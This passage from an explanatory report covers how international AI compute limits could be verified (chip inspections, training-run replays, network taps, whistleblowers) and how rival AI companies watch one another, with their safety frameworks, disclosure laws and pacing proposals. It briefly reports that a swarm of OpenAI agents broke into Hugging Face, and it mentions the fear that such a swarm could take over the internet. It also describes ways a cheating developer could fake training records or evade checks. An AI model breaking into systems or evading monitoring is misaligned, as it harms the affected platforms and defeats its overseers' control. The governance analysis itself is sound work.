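At declared sites, inspectors could compare the building with its plans to check for secret rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Cameras designed to reveal tampering could watch the chips between visits. Declaring a site reveals its location to a possible attacker, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

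Inspectors who confirm that an owner has the 50,000 chips it declared still don't know what the chips are computing. If nobody can check what the chips are doing, the verifier could insist that the owner switch them off, which is much easier to confirm.

### Re-running part of a training run

*How to Catch a GPU* credits this idea to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, a developer regularly saves snapshots of the model and records the code and data used between them. The verifier later picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the snapshot at the end.

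Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and fakes 50 of them. Rerunning 60 intervals chosen at random would catch at least one fake about 95 percent of the time, using 6 percent of the original run's computing.

An honest repetition of a run may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Developers can reduce this problem by recording their random choices and using arithmetic that always rounds in the same way. According to Baker and colleagues, Google trained its first Gemini models on a system that gave the same result every time. A dishonest developer might also pass the test with an invented record of a run it never did, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against this.

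For this test, the verifier needs the model and its training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest running the test in a small, sealed computer cluster. The verifier would supply and guard the chips so that the developer could not rig the result. The developer would control what leaves the cluster and let out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

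### Devices on and around the chips

Chips could also keep their own records. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially.

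These features give the fullest view of what a chip is doing, but only if nobody can break them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. China would also have to trust chips designed by American companies, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both governments can examine a simple device and attach it to existing chips. One such device, a network tap, copies a sample of the data that passes between servers so the verifier can check whether it fits the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives a schematic design for one. Finding undeclared chips would require other methods, which the paper does not cover.

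Power meters are simpler. If a data centre uses more electricity than its declared jobs need, it may be running undeclared ones. But the estimates are rough. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent margin of error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough for the kind of project that Baker and colleagues want to catch.

Progress on these devices has been slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the tools a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips, proofs of training and remote off-switches, were still in research and development. The tools closest to ready mostly suited ordinary monitoring and administration.

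### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Training a leading model involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately read what their company has told the verifier, so they can spot false statements. Staff would also meet the verifier regularly in person. If everyone did this, attending a meeting would not reveal who had complained.

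The verifier could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Both methods could start without new technology, and they make technical methods harder to defeat because a developer would need people to tamper with chips or meters. The two governments could protect trade secrets by agreeing on a narrow list of questions.

Nobody knows how reliable these methods would be. A government could give the forbidden work to a few loyal people and watch them closely. If AI systems took over more of the research, even fewer people would know about it.

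### How sure would the verifier be?

Several weak detection methods can together make a violation likely to be caught. Suppose that three independent methods have a 10, 15 and 20 percent chance of detecting a violation each month. The chance that all three miss it in a given month is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 61 percent. The chance that they all miss it for six months is 0.612⁶, or about 5 percent, so the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching it in that time.

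This assumes that all three methods can detect the same violation. If one looks for hidden data centres, another for false training records and the third for undeclared jobs, a cheat will choose the route with the weakest check. If that check has a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation each month, it will catch only 47 percent of violations within six months. The methods might also fail together. If there is a one-in-five chance that the cheat has found a way around all three, the chance of detection falls from 95 percent to 76 percent.

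Honest countries will sometimes set off alarms too. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country is cheating, and that false alarms occur in 1 percent of months. Using the three methods' combined monthly detection rate of 38.8 percent, the chance that a country is guilty after an alarm is:

*(0.05 × 0.388) ÷ (0.05 × 0.388 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 67 percent*

If false alarms occur in 5 percent of months, a country that sets off an alarm has only a 29 percent chance of being guilty. An honest country would have a 26 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm in any six months, compared with 6 percent at the lower rate, so a government that punished every alarm would soon wreck the agreement.

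Baker and colleagues recommend responding in stages. The verifier would first ask for an explanation and then investigate the suspicious site more closely. If doubts remained, it could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. If the closer investigation detects 80 percent of violations and wrongly accuses 2 percent of honest countries, finding a violation would raise the chance of guilt from 29 percent to 94 percent, and a clean result would lower it to 8 percent.

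### Breakout as algorithms improve

Verification becomes harder as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 H100-equivalents today and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds every year, 10,000 would be enough in just over two years. Data centres with fewer chips than that are hard to spot by satellite. Better chips would also let the same computing power fit into a smaller building.

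A treaty could set a lower limit from the start, but a lower limit would be harder to enforce. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would allow up to 10²⁷, with a licence for the larger runs. Reaching the higher limit would take about 216,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their top speed for 90 days. Reaching the lower one in the same way would take only about 220, which would fit in three shipping containers. MIRI's draft therefore requires monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, which would affect many universities and small companies.

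Governments could instead try to slow improvements in algorithms. If the number of chips needed fell by a third each year instead of by two-thirds, it would take almost six years to fall from 100,000 to 10,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use and others may be undesirable. Research that needs few chips is also harder to monitor than a training run.

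Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what others will soon be able to build.

A country could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it had declared. The other side would know at once, but it would still have to catch up. Chips that needed regular permission to run, like those in Plan A, would prevent this unless the country disabled the lock. But few governments would want a rival to have the power to switch off their data centres, so some designs require several parties to approve a shutdown.

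### Is arms control the wrong approach to AI?

In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that an "IAEA for AI" would fail. Nuclear inspectors can do their job without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces, but inspectors of an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and details of how the country uses it.

One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies that would try to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI, much as missiles in silos became distinct from space rockets. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark or run on special hardware. Members would share military AI only with countries that adopted the same standards.

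A government that wanted to hide a military system could leave out the watermark, so the cartel would need audits. Vaynman and Volpe propose regular audits of military AI systems, but these would run into the same secrecy problem that they see in arms control.

Their argument is also weaker against some limits than others. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to tell military models from civilian ones, but a cap on all very large training runs would not, because it would apply to both. The cap would burden civilian developers too, but inspectors would mainly need to know how many chips a run used and for how long. Baker and colleagues focused on chips partly because large numbers of AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space, while electricity has many uses and algorithms take up almost no space.

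Sealed clusters and confidential computing are meant to let a verifier test a model without seeing it. If they worked, they would weaken the trade-off that puts AI in the dead zone. But engineers have not yet built and tested them well enough for two hostile governments to rely on them. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism therefore fits the tools of 2026 better than the ones researchers hope to build.

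Distrust between Washington and Beijing does not rule out an agreement. States have limited arms in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to War on the Rocks. Political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between rivals possible, according to a summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* on New Books Network.

How much verification a limit needs depends largely on how much a cheater could gain. Vaynman and Volpe think their proposed cartel could survive some cheating, but only if a secret lead would be short and would not let its owner eliminate its rivals. People who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world would reject that assumption and would need much stronger verification before accepting any limit.

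The terms of an agreement also affect how much a country could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a country that already faces 100. By the same reasoning, an agreement that let both countries keep fairly advanced AI might need less intrusive inspections than a ban on it, because a small secret project would have further to go before it gave either country a decisive lead.

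## How do competing AI companies watch and respond to one another?

AI companies can learn about each other more easily than hostile governments can. They hire each other's staff, buy from the same suppliers and use each other's products. But no company can send inspectors into a rival's laboratory, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to do in response to what they learn.

### How companies learn about rivals

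The simplest way to watch a rival is to use its product. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's programming tool, *Wired* reported. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test each other's systems. Anthropic still allowed OpenAI to run benchmarks and safety tests. Later that month, each company published the results of safety tests on the other's models.

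Public benchmarks sometimes give rivals an early look at unreleased models. In spring 2024, users of a website that compares chatbots' answers noticed a strong model with an unfamiliar name. It was GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May.

Staff who change employers take knowledge with them even if they take no documents. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this, and a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026.

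Hiring can spread precautions as well as secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, though this is his own impression and reflects well on his company.

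Companies may also learn about rivals through shared suppliers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several leading developers. Reuters reported that Google then planned to stop using Scale. Meta could have learned from Scale's work what Google's researchers were doing. Cloud companies also know how much computing power their customers order. Google sells computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI, though there is no public evidence that Google's AI researchers see the orders.

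### Do rivals make companies hurry?

Companies rarely admit that a competitor made them hurry. In these three cases, the evidence for a link varies.

| Rival's move | Response | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google managers declare a "code red" in December and announce the Bard chatbot in February 2023 | Strong: press reports of internal orders |
| Google schedules its developer conference for 14 May 2024 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o on 13 May | Moderate: accounts from unnamed staff |
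| Google releases Gemini 3, November 2025 | OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, declares a "code red", and GPT-5.2 follows on 11 December | Mixed: a leaked memo, but an executive said it did not determine the release date |

In the first case, Google also considered weakening its precautions. *The New York Times* reported in January 2023 that the company had planned a faster route through its ethics reviews and might "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

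*The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o because executives wanted to announce it before Google's conference. OpenAI had already told *The Washington Post* that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had less than a week to do so, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI disputed that it had compromised on safety, and *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) notes that the company was relying more on automated tests, which are faster. That could also explain the shorter testing time, so shorter testing is weak evidence of pressure from rivals unless someone inside the company confirms the reason.

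Delays are just as hard to interpret. On 11 July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong competing model, the same day. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI wanted the extra time to test its model's safety or to make it more competitive.

### What the safety frameworks allow if a rival is careless

The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and choose safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all let a rival's conduct affect these decisions, but in different ways.

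OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a clause, added in April 2025, that lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI was still using the framework in 2026.

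Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google considers other companies' models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. The framework has no separate clause about reckless rivals. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards against misuse, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It can also accept its protection against theft as adequate if it is at least as strong as that of similar models. Outsiders can test a public model's safeguards but can rarely see how well a rival guards its weights.

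Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises less. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its firmest promises to delay depend on what it knows about competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

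| Company | Effect of rivals' conduct | Evidence required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | Rigorous confirmation that the risks have changed | Public notice; no meaningful rise in overall risk; stays safer than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | May treat its own release as adding little risk if similar public models have few safeguards | No specific standard | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
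| Anthropic, if it is ahead | Must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, if rivals are careful | Must delay until it matches their protection | Strong evidence that all relevant competitors can argue convincingly that their models are safe | Covers only highly capable models |

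Secrecy therefore has opposite effects under the OpenAI and Anthropic policies. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it cannot tell what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply in that case, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. To show that it is ahead, Anthropic would also have to prove a negative, as the CIA did during the missile gap. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

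Anthropic can also proceed partly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Its report on those risks must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

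### Pointless sacrifice or a race to the bottom?

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. In July 2026 Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, says that earlier versions of the policy also warned that the company might drop important commitments if others did not keep similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI accepts that honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

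The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already download a model that helps them attack hospitals' computers, refusing the same help elsewhere may protect few hospitals. The argument is weaker when the danger is losing control of an AI, because a second dangerous system adds to the risk from the first. If each of two systems independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent, almost double the risk from one system.

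Google's framework partly reflects this distinction. When Google assesses how safely it can deploy a model, it takes other public models' capabilities into account only for misuse risks. Anthropic's rules on comparing risks with competitors' are not limited to misuse.

Small concessions can also add up. If five companies relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the overall risk by 2 percent because it considers that too little to matter, together they raise it by about 10 percent. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the careless rival limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but that limit loosens whenever the rival lowers its standards. None of the clauses quoted here sets a date for restoring the old safeguards.

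### What the law makes companies disclose

Compulsory disclosure could give companies better evidence about one another. The two main sets of rules are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the binding AI Act.

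The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. METR (2025) interprets it as requiring companies to describe how they will assess and reduce severe risks. Companies send their full framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

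| | Available to rivals | Available only to others | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Summaries, with sensitive details removed | The AI Office gets full reports and notice of serious incidents | The main report on a model is due around its release |
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports on released models | The state gets incident reports and risk summaries | Rivals see the general rules but not the summaries |
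| Anthropic's own policy | Redacted risk reports every three to six months | Some staff, and sometimes outside reviewers, see fuller versions | Public analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses much greater risks than earlier ones |

Suppose a company begins using a powerful new model internally in January and releases it in July. Under SB 53, California might receive a summary of the risks by the end of March, but rivals might learn nothing through the law until July. Rivals could learn of such a model earlier under Anthropic's policy, but the policy's 30-day period begins only when Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic may also withhold details of its training methods.

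Competitors can learn more from these rules about a company's precautions than about its progress. They can copy a useful test or notice that a promised safeguard has disappeared. But they cannot check most of the results, and different rules may use different definitions. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the EU and Californian requirements, uses legal compute thresholds that the company's main safety framework does not.

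New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The reports go to the state, so faster reporting will not necessarily help competitors.

### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

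Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

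*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

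Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much.

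Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. If it takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability, six such waits would add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, much closer to the time Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

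Other critics object to Anthropic's position in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, opposed letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, and considers even its best practices inadequate.

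### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can use a new model for research without telling anyone, so a rival cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promise to wait unless someone inside Anthropic checks.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

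In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR could be especially useful because it is present in both companies and could tell each whether the other was following its safety rules, without revealing how either trains its models. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, faster detection of this kind can make restraint easier to sustain. But a 14-day wait could end before METR published anything about it, and a redaction might remove the detail that a rival needed.

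METR also can't order a company to change its conduct, as a regulator can with a bank. It can mainly report what it finds. If it depends on a company's permission to stay, it may hesitate to criticise that company, even if the company has no veto. The arrangements were only weeks old in December 2026, so there was little evidence of how they worked in a serious dispute.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

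The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including many that fix prices or limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

AI companies that agreed to release models more slowly might not be able to defend the agreement in court on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

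There are reasons to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. They had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. These statements show support for slowing down but do not by themselves prove an agreement.

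The case shows that leading by example can create a legal difficulty. A company may lawfully decide on its own to delay a model. But if it announces the delay in the hope that rivals will follow, and they do, a court may have to decide whether the companies acted independently.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

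There are several narrower options:

- **Official guidance.** Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This would help companies share test results, but it might not protect an agreement to delay models.
- **Existing exceptions.** Evan Miller, a lawyer writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks current law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' request implies.
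- **A government-run channel.** Each company would report separately to an agency, which would pass on only what the others needed to know. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants some protection from antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.
- **A law for everyone.** If Congress required every leading developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

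The last option best answers the charge that the leaders are protecting themselves, because elected officials would decide the pace. A badly designed law could still favour them, for instance if only large companies could afford to comply. A government channel would be quicker to set up, but it would put several companies' secrets in one place and make the agency a tempting target for spies.

### Two rivals decide what to reveal

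Anthropic and OpenAI used something close to a government channel in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026).

The week before had shown what could happen without coordination. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours and apparently conflicting warnings from companies and officials. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

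The companies said in their statement that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They said they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms or publish their methods.

They also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. Those dates could have shown rivals which company was ahead and how quickly its models were improving. But the announcement still revealed that both companies had unreleased models capable of making such discoveries, and that there were weaknesses to find. A foreign laboratory could reasonably decide to look for the same ones.

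The risk was probably worth taking, because banks and governments cannot replace vulnerable cryptography unless they know it is vulnerable. Also, two companies had made such discoveries independently, so a third might soon do so without any hint.

Coordination was easier here than it would be for a slowdown. Both companies depended on the cryptography they were warning about, and neither had to give up customers or delay a model. They also had only one government to consult, and it wanted to calm the public as much as they did.
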